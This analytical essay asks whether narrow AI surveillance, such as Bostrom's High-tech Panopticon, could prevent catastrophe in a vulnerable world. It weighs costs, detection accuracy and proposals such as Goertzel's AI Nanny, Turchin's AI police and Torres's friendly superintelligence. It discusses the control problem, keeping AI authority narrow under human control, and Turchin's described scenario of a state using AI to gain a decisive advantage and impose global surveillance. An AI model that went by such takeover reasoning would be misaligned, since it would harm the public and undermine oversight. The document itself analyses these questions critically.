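# Can narrow AI surveillance prevent catastrophe in a vulnerable world without entrenching authoritarian rule?

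## What is a vulnerable world, and why might it call for preventive policing?

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that some future invention will make the ruin of civilization close to certain unless societies first become far better at stopping dangerous individuals, at solving conflicts between states, or at both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named and defined the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Looser versions are older. *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives Bertrand Russell's 1945 address to the House of Lords on the atomic bomb as an early example. But Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), knew of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

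Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than special care in choosing what to invent. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

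Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conferences, raised an obvious weakness of the metaphor when he interviewed Bostrom on stage in April 2019. An urn with fixed contents suggests that the future is already settled, but people decide what to build and how to use it. Bostrom answered, in the transcript that Amara hosts, that a technology only opens up options and that human choice decides what happens next. His argument assumes little about those choices, only that a few out of millions of people who could do something terrible would do it.

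### Easy nukes

The paper's main thought experiment starts from a real event in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction while on a walk. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

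Szilard would then have had no good option. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. A government that believed him might have closed every physics department, but the dismissed students and professors would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. Confiscating the materials would have worked little better, because glass and metal are so common. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the destruction of a few cities leads to on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials, paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, all in a society that has given up electricity. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build more.

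Physics rules this out, but Bostrom's point is that in 1933, before anyone had done the relevant physics, nobody had good grounds for confidence that bombs would be hard to make. Anderson objected that if nuclear explosions were easy, they would have happened naturally and the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose yet almost never happen by chance. Nielsen makes the same reply at more length, arguing that undirected natural processes move through the possible arrangements of matter very slowly, while someone who understands the science can go straight to the dangerous ones.

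Nielsen also gives an example consistent with the known laws of physics. In it, a planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sand, and burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. The fire would then sustain itself and spread across the planet's surface. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood a good deal of chemistry, and after that any of them could start the fire. The example shows that a vulnerable world is physically possible, but it isn't evidence that Earth is one.

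### The hypothesis stated exactly

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization" extremely likely, unless civilization moves far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition".

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, it is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, which by his figures cut world GDP by no more than about 15 per cent and was mostly reversed within a few years. He mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at human extinction, but he chose a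 lower one because he wants to know when the consequences of carrying on as now would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

Bostrom calls the present world order the "semi-anarchic default condition" and describes it by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, the capacity for global governance is limited, and states have no reliable way to solve coordination problems between them when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and governments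 act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers a degree of anarchy within states. No functioning state has eliminated murder, although all of them forbid it. Societies survive that failure because one murderer can do only limited damage, and the hypothesis is largely about what happens when that limit no longer holds.

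Nielsen proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own destruction near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and says he implicitly believed the friendly version for most of his life before taking Bostrom's seriously.

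### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. The more destructive the technology, the harder it can be to use and still qualify. If anybody could make a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would clearly be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make a bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not qualify. It would qualify if the same five people could spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single point of release, because one success would be enough to devastate civilization.

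Even if each person able to carry out an attack is very unlikely to do so, an attack becomes likely when there are enough such people. If each of $N$ people has a small independent chance $p$ of attacking, the chance that at least one of them does is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ at one in a million, that comes to 63 per cent for a million capable people and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. If each attacker can destroy only one city, devastating civilization takes many attackers, but they need not coordinate. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which in today's population would be upwards of 8,000 people. His evidence is qualitative, and he does not derive the figure from data. He notes that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and that human motives include ideological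 hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. The conclusion holds despite a large error in the figure if a single attacker can kill billions, but it depends more on the figure's accuracy if devastation takes hundreds of attackers.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have both the ability to devastate civilization and an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike", which would destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate. From the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to have enough nuclear forces left after an attack to retaliate, and many strategists credit this with preventing war between them. If technology had made a safe first strike possible, each side might have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

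In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up to devastation even without a powerful actor. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary emissions would bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Type-0 covers accidents, in which a technology carries a hidden risk and well-meaning, well-coordinated people go ahead with it because they have misjudged the danger. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Nine years earlier, the Manhattan Project's scientists had relied on the same general kind of calculation to conclude that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

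Policing that can stop any individual is central only to Type-1. Perfect surveillance of its own citizens does not reduce a state's incentive to strike first, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control might make Type-2a dangers worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. With Type-2b, emissions build up slowly, so a government can penalize polluters afterwards and it hardly matters if a few escape. Bostrom allows for Type-2b exceptions, such as an invention that made organized crime far more scalable. In a Type-0 case, there is no plot for the police to discover.

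### Four routes to stabilization

The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because it is conditional on technological development continuing and the semi-anarchic condition persisting. Bostrom derives four possible escapes from the definition: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, or establishing effective global governance.

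He largely dismisses restricting technology as a general solution. By "technology" he means scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as well as machines, so a complete halt would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere. He would consider the resulting permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe in itself. He does support slowing particular lines of work, such as research on using lasers to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development. This gives the world more time, but it does not help for long if destruction stays easier than defence however far technology advances.

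He thinks changing motives is no more promising against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reasoning is sound if, as he assumes, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilization. It might be one, ten, a thousand or a hundred thousand, with each about equally likely. In a simple version of the calculation, suppose the residual contains $n$ people and the number needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one up to some figure above $n$. The probability that $n$ people are enough is then proportional to $\log n$, and halving the residual lowers it by the fraction $\log 2/\log n$. For a residual of a thousand people that is 10 per cent, for 8,000 about 8 per cent, and for a million 5 per cent. Halving the residual could reduce the risk much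 more if there were reason to think that devastation takes roughly as many attackers as actually exist.

Changing motives is more promising in other cases. Shifting the attitudes of a handful of governments could considerably reduce a Type-2a danger. While a new technology is still confined to specialist laboratories, careful staff screening could for a few years keep it from people who would misuse it.

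That leaves policing and governance, and Bostrom thinks a general ability to stabilize the world would need both. Policing without governance fails in the Type-2 cases for the reasons above, and can also fail in Type-1 cases. If one person with a pathogen can kill billions, a single country that declines to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, leaves everyone else exposed.

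### Why deterrence fails

Most policing works after the fact. The state catches and punishes some offenders, and the prospect of punishment deters many others. This can greatly reduce a crime without ending it, which is tolerable for ordinary crimes.

Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual because the threat of punishment works only on someone who would rather avoid the penalty than commit the act. Bostrom defines the residual as actors who would go ahead even if doing so harmed them greatly. He therefore argues that deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught. It might still work on some of the other people who would misuse a black ball, such as extortionists who hope to live and spend the money. But those it did not deter would be enough to destroy a city, and arresting them afterwards would not undo the harm.

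The other familiar measures also have gaps. Censorship cannot stop independent rediscovery, and restricting materials does nothing when the ingredients are as common as glass. Bostrom therefore argues for preventive policing, in which states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears cameras and microphones and AI interprets the recordings. The surveillance would have to meet a standard of reliability that no police force has ever worked to for any crime. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a popular restatement of the argument, Bostrom and van der Merwe write that if the technology is destructive and easy enough, even one person slipping past the surveillance would be unacceptable.

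### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom told *Cherwell*, an Oxford student newspaper, that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", though readers often take it that way. *Cherwell* headlined its report on the TED interview *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* (2019). Bostrom said he was observing that two structural features of the present order leave the world exposed to a black ball, and that a general capacity to stabilize civilization would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, along with good ways of resolving the worst global coordination problems. In the TED interview, he had spoken of "huge downsides" and "massive risks" in both surveillance and global governance.

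Bostrom was right to distinguish, for Cherwell, between saying that a general defence requires surveillance and saying that anyone should build it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Asked in the TED interview whether humanity lives in a vulnerable world, he said that it was hard to say, that the urn might also hold "golden balls" which protect against black ones, and that he did not know in which order they would come out. His paper offers a "pro tanto reason", a consideration that counts in favour of something but that other considerations may outweigh. He admits to saying almost nothing about the downsides, because they are already well known. He gives no verdict on the overall balance, and he and van der Merwe still gave none two years later.

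He also limits the argument to the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, so it does not support surveillance for other ends. He says it might be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, especially biotechnology. But he also points out that a full surveillance system would take years to build, and there might be only days of warning.

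Bostrom says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That is too generous to surveillance, since the hypothesis could be true solely because of dangers between states, and watching citizens would then do little good. The case for surveillance depends on the smaller probability that a Type-1 technology will appear, that narrower controls will not contain it, and that constant monitoring would. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these is, and someone could accept every definition in his paper and still think the last very unlikely.

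### Narrow and general AI

No state could employ enough people to watch everyone all the time, so any such system would rely heavily on AI, and it matters whether that AI is narrow or general. Narrow AI performs one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). General AI can do most intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets its threshold at roughly the level of a median human and reserves "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. By that standard, AlphaGo is not superintelligent, because it is superhuman only at the board game Go. The line between narrow and general AI is not sharp, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarizes a proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that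 replaces it with five degrees of generality. Today's leading models, which write, program and interpret video but were not built for any one of these jobs, fall somewhere along that scale.

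## What would the monitoring have to do, and could narrow AI do it?

In Bostrom's one-paragraph description of his High-tech Panopticon, machines watch and sort, while people question, decide and arrest. Whether narrow AI is good enough depends mostly on how much understanding the sorting requires, which varies a great deal with the kind of attack.

### From the tag to the arrest

In Bostrom's scenario, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex open around the clock, where a "freedom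 officer" watches on several screens and listens through headphones.

The officer's mildest response is to ask the wearer, through the tag, for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone, and police may arrest a wearer who keeps ignoring warnings to stop. People may take the tag off only where fixed sensors already cover the space, which in Bostrom's picture includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Encrypted messaging would not hide a plot, because the cameras can record the plotter's screen and keyboard.

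This sequence of warnings suits ordinary offenders better than the people the system exists to stop. A warning may well stop someone burning rubbish illegally, but it will not stop a member of the apocalyptic residual, who will learn from it that the police have noticed and will have reason to hurry. If an attack takes only minutes to finish, the officer would have to skip the warnings and send armed police after a brief look at the feed, and each mistake would then do more harm to innocent people.

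Bostrom sketches some variants in his notes. Glasses could replace the necklace. The device might be required only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". That would be far cheaper, but it assumes that the authorities already know roughly who is dangerous. Or the AI could remove identities from each suspicious clip, send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities if at least ten of them thought it worth investigating. That would take the first decision away from officials, but it would require a lot of labour. If the software flagged each wearer once a day, every citizen would have to watch a hundred clips a day. If it flagged each wearer once a month, every citizen would have to watch about three a day.

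### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the system cost about 140 US dollars per person per year, the whole world could have it for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With GDP measured in the usual way, at market exchange rates, the share would have been 1.25 per cent in 2019, when he published. About 7.7 billion people were alive that year, so the system would have cost 1.08 trillion dollars, and the World Economic Forum's *The $86 trillion world economy* (2019) puts world GDP at 86 trillion dollars.

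For 2019, the claim holds only if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, which values the same goods at the same price in every country and so gives more weight to poorer ones. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output that year at 88.5 trillion dollars by market rates and 140.6 trillion by purchasing power, so the system would cost 1.2 per cent of output by the first measure and 0.77 per cent by the second. The World Bank had a lower purchasing-power figure, 133 trillion, which makes the share 0.81 per cent. Market rates are the better guide to the cost of cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power is the better guide to the cost of officers' wages. On the IMF's projections for 2026, the claim holds by either measure. With about 8.3 billion people, 140 dollars each comes to 0.92 per cent of output at market rates and 0.52 per cent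 at purchasing power, though some of the growth in GDP is inflation, which would raise the cost of the system too.

The 140 dollars is much less certain than the GDP figures. Bostrom offers it as a condition, not an estimate, and does not break it down. For a rough illustration, suppose half of it pays for officers, who each cost 20,000 dollars a year on average worldwide. That buys one officer for every 286 people, or about 29 million officers. If each works 2,000 hours a year, every person gets seven hours of an officer's attention annually, or about 70 seconds a day. The software would therefore have to discard more than 99.9 per cent of all footage and still keep the rare clip that matters. Without AI, watching everyone around the clock would take more than four officers per person.

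Bostrom also thinks that such a system could pay for itself. If it worked as intended, it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime, and governments would spend less on police, courts and prisons. But a system legally confined to mass-casualty attacks would lose most of those savings, because they depend on using it against ordinary crime. Finance ministries would constantly press its operators to widen its scope.

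### Six tasks

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task people can perform, developers can probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. We can therefore judge whether narrow AI could do each part of the monitoring by asking whether anyone could construct such a score, which usually means collecting examples along with the right answers.

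| Task | What it involves | Is narrow AI enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people | Match a face, voice or device to a record | Yes |
| Recognize objects and actions | Name the tool, the container, the movement of the hands | Yes, for anything on a prepared list |
| Infer intent | Work out why someone is doing it | Only in part |
| Recognize an unlisted method | See the danger in something nobody has described | No |
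| Decide | Ignore, question or send someone | For routine cases |
| Intercept | Reach the person in time | For finding the way, not for the confrontation |

Identifying people matters less than one might expect. Each tag is already assigned to someone, so the software mainly has to check that the right person is wearing it. The software can recognize a dangerous act without knowing who is committing it, and the police need a name only when they make the arrest.

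Intent is much harder to detect. A student growing bacteria for a thesis and a terrorist growing them for a weapon might make the same movements for weeks. The evidence of what each plans to do is mostly in what they have read, bought and said, and in whether their explanations are credible. Narrow tools can collect some of this evidence. One might score messages for threats, and another might look for odd purchases. Interpreting the evidence as a whole takes broad knowledge of why people do things, including why a novelist might spend a month reading about nerve gas. There is also little training data, since very few people have attempted mass murder with an advanced technology, and the next attempt may not resemble earlier ones. How well current AI does on real text and video is a separate empirical question.

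Narrow AI fails outright at the fourth task. In the "easy nukes" scenario, suppose that the day after somebody discovers the trick, a camera records a person putting a piece of metal between two sheets of glass and connecting a battery. An ordinary object recognizer would identify all three things correctly and raise no alarm, because nothing in its training marked the combination as dangerous. To raise one, it would have to reason from physics to the consequence, as Szilard did. Software that flags whatever is unusual does not solve this, because people do harmless unusual things all day and an unknown weapon might look quite ordinary.

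Once the authorities know the method of attack, spotting it becomes a narrow task, because they can stage examples, film them and train a classifier. But this takes time, and they might have only hours or days to respond in Bostrom's example, where a blogger explains how anyone could use last week's laboratory result to cause mass destruction. The method would also be hard to keep secret, since a list of what to look for describes how to attack, and officers would learn from their alerts which arrangements of objects matter. With 29 million officers, the secret would not last. The system could keep them ignorant by sending only an order to stop a certain person, but then they could not judge whether the machine had made a mistake, which is much the same dilemma Szilard faced with his colleagues.

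In Bostrom's design, the officer supplies the general intelligence that deciding requires and narrow software lacks. This works well, within limits. The officer has about a minute and is unlikely to be a virologist, so hard cases would have to go to a much smaller number of specialists. Officers would also need a rule about how much suspicion is enough to act on. Bostrom mentions an extreme policy of locking up anyone who, according to some unreliable set of indicators, has a greater than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after losing a few cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Better software would not settle how many innocent people it is right to jail, because that is a moral and political question.

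Interception is largely a matter of time. Let $L$ be the time between the first recognizable sign of an attack and its completion. If the software takes $d$ to raise a flag, the officer takes $r$ to review it and the police take $t$ to arrive, they can stop the attack only if

$$d + r + t < L.$$

AI can bring $d$ down to seconds. It reduces $t$ much less, because $t$ depends on roads, distances and the number of police, and may be hours in a remote area. Drones would shorten the journey, but a drone that arrives before any person must either wait or use force by itself.

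### How long, how visible, how distinctive

Bostrom says that whether a state could intercept an attack depends on how long the technology takes to deploy, how observable the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from behaviour that society wants to permit. He does not work through cases, but his scenarios provide examples.

The most favourable case is a bulky, low-yield nuclear bomb that takes a team a year to build. Investigators would have months to find it, the device is hard to hide, and hardly anyone does similar work for innocent reasons. Narrow detectors for known materials and components might do very well. But Bostrom thinks this kind of bomb may not threaten civilization.

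With "easy nukes", the cameras would still record everything, and the exact arrangement of parts might distinguish a bomb from the work of glaziers and electricians, who handle the same materials daily. But assembly might take only a few minutes, so the police would arrive too late unless they were already on the street. Occasional failures would be survivable, though, because each would destroy one city rather than civilization.

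The biological case, in which a small group also needs a year, presents the opposite problem. The system has plenty of time, but a camera would show only people moving clear liquids between tubes. The danger lies in the strain or the genetic sequence, which might appear briefly on a screen or not at all, and vaccine researchers use much of the same equipment and many of the same procedures. The system would still have to catch every such group.

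These cases suggest that the properties that make a technology easy to misuse also make its misuse hard to detect in time. If it needs few steps, common materials and little skill, the police have little to notice and little time to act, so the monitoring has to be extremely fast. Technologies that are harder to misuse leave more traces, but they count as Type-1 vulnerabilities only if a single success would do enormous damage, so the monitoring has to be almost perfect.

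In 2019, Bostrom nevertheless considered it plausible that a state using existing technology "to the fullest extent" could stabilize "a considerable chunk" of the Type-1 range. He is probably right about methods that are slow, visible and already known. Full deployment would include inspectors and laboratory visits as well as cameras, and machines have become a good deal better at interpreting video since he wrote. But nobody knows where in the range dangerous inventions fall, so nobody can say how big the chunk is. It also seems to consist mostly of technologies that need unusual equipment or materials, and a state might get much of the same protection against those by watching the suppliers.

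Governments that have the capacity for surveillance may also fail to use it well. In the EA Forum discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author accepted that Bostrom's case was only pro tanto, but still rejected his claim that a sufficiently deadly biological black ball would make mass surveillance necessary. The author replied that even then, surveillance does good only if governments actually use it to stop the pandemic and do not cause more harm with it afterwards, and that both seemed unlikely. This does not refute Bostrom's claim about what a general defence would need, since a capacity can be necessary even if governments fail to use it. It does count against inferring that building a technology would make people safer just because it could stop an attack.

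### Goertzel's AI Nanny

If recognizing unknown dangers takes broad understanding, one answer is to build a machine that has it. Ben Goertzel proposed this in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), several years before Bostrom's paper. Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, worried about the "Singularity", a period in which machine intelligence and other technologies would advance too fast for anyone to predict or control. He wanted to delay it until people understood how to make it go well. His *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also presents such a machine as protection against the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

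The Nanny would be a general AI somewhat smarter than humans, perhaps by as much as humans are smarter than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its mission, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

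Goertzel argues that the Nanny needs so much intelligence because people will become less and less able to monitor the technologies they are creating. When asked how the Nanny would recognize an invention smarter than itself in time to stop it, he compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the creative projects of a room full of chimpanzees. The comparison explains why the Nanny might succeed where an object recognizer fails. It also implies that people could not check the Nanny's work, just as the chimpanzees could not check their supervisor's.

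According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the idea, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Goertzel disagrees. He thinks the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping an AI's goals intact while it repeatedly redesigns itself, and the Nanny would not redesign itself. He has a point, but the Nanny's builders would still have to specify its goals exactly, and he concedes that there is no perfect solution to that problem. He would have the Nanny consider that it might be misinterpreting its goals, but he admits that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He also considers the possibility that somebody notices a fatal flaw shortly after launch.

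Goertzel is right that the fourth task in the table, recognizing a new weapon, needs something like general intelligence. But his Nanny would also command robots, pursue its own goals and govern for two centuries, none of which that task requires.

### Turchin's AI police

In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin proposes a protective AI system without a superhuman mind. He argues that a superintelligent Nanny would bring back the control problem it was supposed to postpone. His alternative, which he calls "AI Police", would get its power from large amounts of data and other resources rather than from cleverness. Its main purpose would be to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, which he assumes nobody can make safe, but it would also watch for biological and nuclear threats.

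He says the AI police would do what intelligence agencies already do, but without blind spots. Monitoring tools in every capable research centre would look for illegal AI work. Other software would look for early signs of danger and pick out people for closer attention. His model for this is a New Orleans program in which police used Palantir software to identify potential criminals from their activity on social networks.

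Someone would have to impose this monitoring on every country, and Turchin describes an alarming way to do it. The intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably American or Chinese, would use narrow AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world, and then use that lead to install global surveillance. Turchin says he is not recommending the plan, only describing what a hypothetical rational agent would do, and that carrying it out could be "both dangerous and immoral". He would prefer countries to set up a committee for global risks at the United Nations, though he thinks even the committee would need AI police.

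Turchin lists many dangers. A state's lead might last no more than a year, and a state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. Success could produce a totalitarian world government, which he counts as an existential risk, following earlier work by Bostrom. Corrupt officials might run the system for private gain, and people who resisted it might turn to catastrophic terrorism. Highly centralized systems also tend to have a blind spot at their own centre, so he wonders whether widespread transparency or a less centralized network could work instead.

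These dangers come from the people who control the AI and the reach they give it, so making the AI narrower does not reduce them. Turchin's proposal does avoid the risk of a machine that escapes control, which is an advantage if he is right that nobody can build a safe superintelligence.

It is less clear that his system would work. He concedes that a world government that avoids more advanced AI may fail to foresee new risks, while one that adopts it faces the control problem again. This is the same difficulty as with unlisted methods, on a larger scale. Forbidden AI research, the activity he most wants to stop, is also among the hardest to distinguish from permitted behaviour, because from the outside it looks like any other programming. He also uses the word "narrow" very broadly. His tools include simulations that predict what people will do, and a program that would need to understand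 most things, because it has to turn any real-world situation into a game for a strategy engine to play.

Turchin's plan also assumed that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind. That was a fair description of 2018, but general-purpose models now lead the field. A companion paper, *First human upload as AI Nanny*, considers another source of general understanding, either a working model of a human mind or a group of people equipped with narrow AI. The group is more practical and is close to how Bostrom's monitoring stations would operate.

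### Torres and the friendly superintelligence

Turchin and Bostrom both assume that the state doing the watching stays in charge. Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, questions this. Emerging technologies are giving individuals and small groups unprecedented power to attack, so some scholars have proposed that states become somewhat less liberal and monitor their citizens on a large scale. But Torres argues that the spread of offensive power also weakens the state's ability to enforce its laws, and that the only plausible escape, "at least from our present vantage point", is a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence.

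The objection to surveillance is serious, because a group that can destroy a city can also destroy the monitoring stations, data centres and police units that watch it. But it does not follow that monitoring by people and machines could never work. People can use a weapon against the state only after they have made it, and a working Panopticon would catch them while they were still making it. The danger would be greatest during the years it takes to build the system, when the state already has opponents with new weapons but cannot yet see what they are doing. If Torres is right about the trend, the lesson might be to build the system early or to keep the weapons from spreading.

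The case for superintelligence is weaker. It works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against every alternative, including controls on materials and services that would leave most people unwatched. It also depends on making a superintelligence safe, which Turchin considers hopeless and Goertzel thought far beyond the science of his day. Narrow AI might fail to prevent attacks, but the proposed replacement does not exist and would have to arrive before the black ball does. Torres concludes that researchers should prioritize the control problem, which is reasonable advice even if the rest of the argument fails.

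### Narrow capability and narrow authority

When Goertzel, Turchin and Torres wrote, an AI system was either a specialized tool or a hypothetical superhuman mind. General-purpose models fall between the two, and they now do surveillance work. An older video system needs a separately trained detector for each thing it looks for. A general-purpose model can apply a written instruction to footage without retraining, such as to report anyone who connects a battery to metal held between sheets of glass. It can also read a suspect's messages, compare them with a list of purchases and write a summary for the officer. This helps with three of the tasks that narrow AI does badly, which are judging intent from context, helping an officer with unfamiliar science and responding to new methods of attack. The authorities could tell the model about a new method within minutes of learning of it. The model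 might also recognize a method that nobody had listed, if its training covered enough physics or biology.

Whether a surveillance system built on such a model is narrow depends on whether we mean what it is able to do or what its operators allow it to do. Its capability is narrow if it can perform only a few kinds of task, and its authority is narrow if it receives only certain data, answers only certain questions and can take only certain actions. A general model would have very narrow authority if, for example, it saw only orders for synthetic DNA and could only send flags to a human reviewer. A face-matching program can do only one thing, but it has a great deal of authority if every match automatically cancels somebody's passport and sends the police.

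Separating capability from authority changes the order of the proposals. Goertzel's Nanny has broad capability and almost unlimited authority. Turchin narrows the capability but leaves the authority nearly as wide, which is why the dangers of his proposal are political. The software in Bostrom's Panopticon has fairly little authority, since it only passes feeds to an officer, but the whole system, including the officers, has more authority than any police force in history.

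Aguirre, writing about AI safety, reaches a similar conclusion. He treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties, and thinks the real danger comes from combining high levels of all three. He favours "Tool AI", which can include general-purpose models as long as people keep guaranteed control over them. By that standard, a very capable general model that analyses video and reports to an officer could be acceptable, but one that chose suspects and dispatched drones on its own would not be.

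However, narrow authority is easier to undo than narrow capability. Aguirre points out that a chess program may play surprising moves but will only play chess, whereas even the range of things a general model will do is hard to predict. Operators can also redirect a general model from bomb-makers to strike organizers by rewriting a sentence, while a specialized detector would need new examples and new training. But narrow tools can be easy to redirect too. An operator can switch a face-matching program from terrorists to dissidents by changing the list of names. In either case, the limits have to come from outside the model, through laws, access controls and divided permissions, and these are only as reliable as the institutions that enforce them.

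A model that could recognize unlisted weapons would need to contain knowledge of how to make them, which creates a further risk. An attacker who stole it, or an insider who could question it freely, might learn more from it than from any list of banned materials. Restricting its output to a flag reduces that risk, but the officer then gets no explanation for the flag.

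## How accurate would detection have to be?

A monitoring system can err by flagging an innocent person (a false positive) or by failing to flag a real plotter (a miss). Lowering the threshold for flagging someone usually reduces misses but increases false positives. Preventing catastrophe requires very low rates of both. Plotters are so rare that they would otherwise be hard to pick out from the innocent people flagged with them, and even a few misses may be too many because each plotter could do so much harm.

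### What a flag is worth

How much a flag means depends on three numbers. The sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real plotters whom the system flags. The false positive rate, $f$, is the share of innocent people whom it flags. The base rate, $b$, is the share of the monitored population that really is planning an attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a flagged person is a plotter:

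$$P(\text{plotter}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose, following Bostrom, that one person in a million is a plotter, which makes 8,300 plotters in a world of 8.3 billion people. A system with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag 8,217 of them and about 8.3 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a plotter. Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, since it would add only 83 plotters to a list of more than eight million people. A flagged person's chance of being a plotter would rise substantially only if the false positive rate fell or the authorities screened a smaller, riskier group.

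"Accuracy" is a poor guide here. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.9999 per cent of the population.

Bostrom's guess that a frightened public would accept a hundred innocent prisoners per plotter implies a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, which would still put 830,000 innocent people in prison. His 1 per cent threshold for locking people up is nearly the same standard, because one plotter among 101 prisoners is about 1 per cent. Either way, the evidence against a person picked out of the whole population would have to be 10,000 times as likely to come from a plotter as from an innocent person. A DNA match can be that strong, but a clip of someone mixing chemicals would usually be far weaker.

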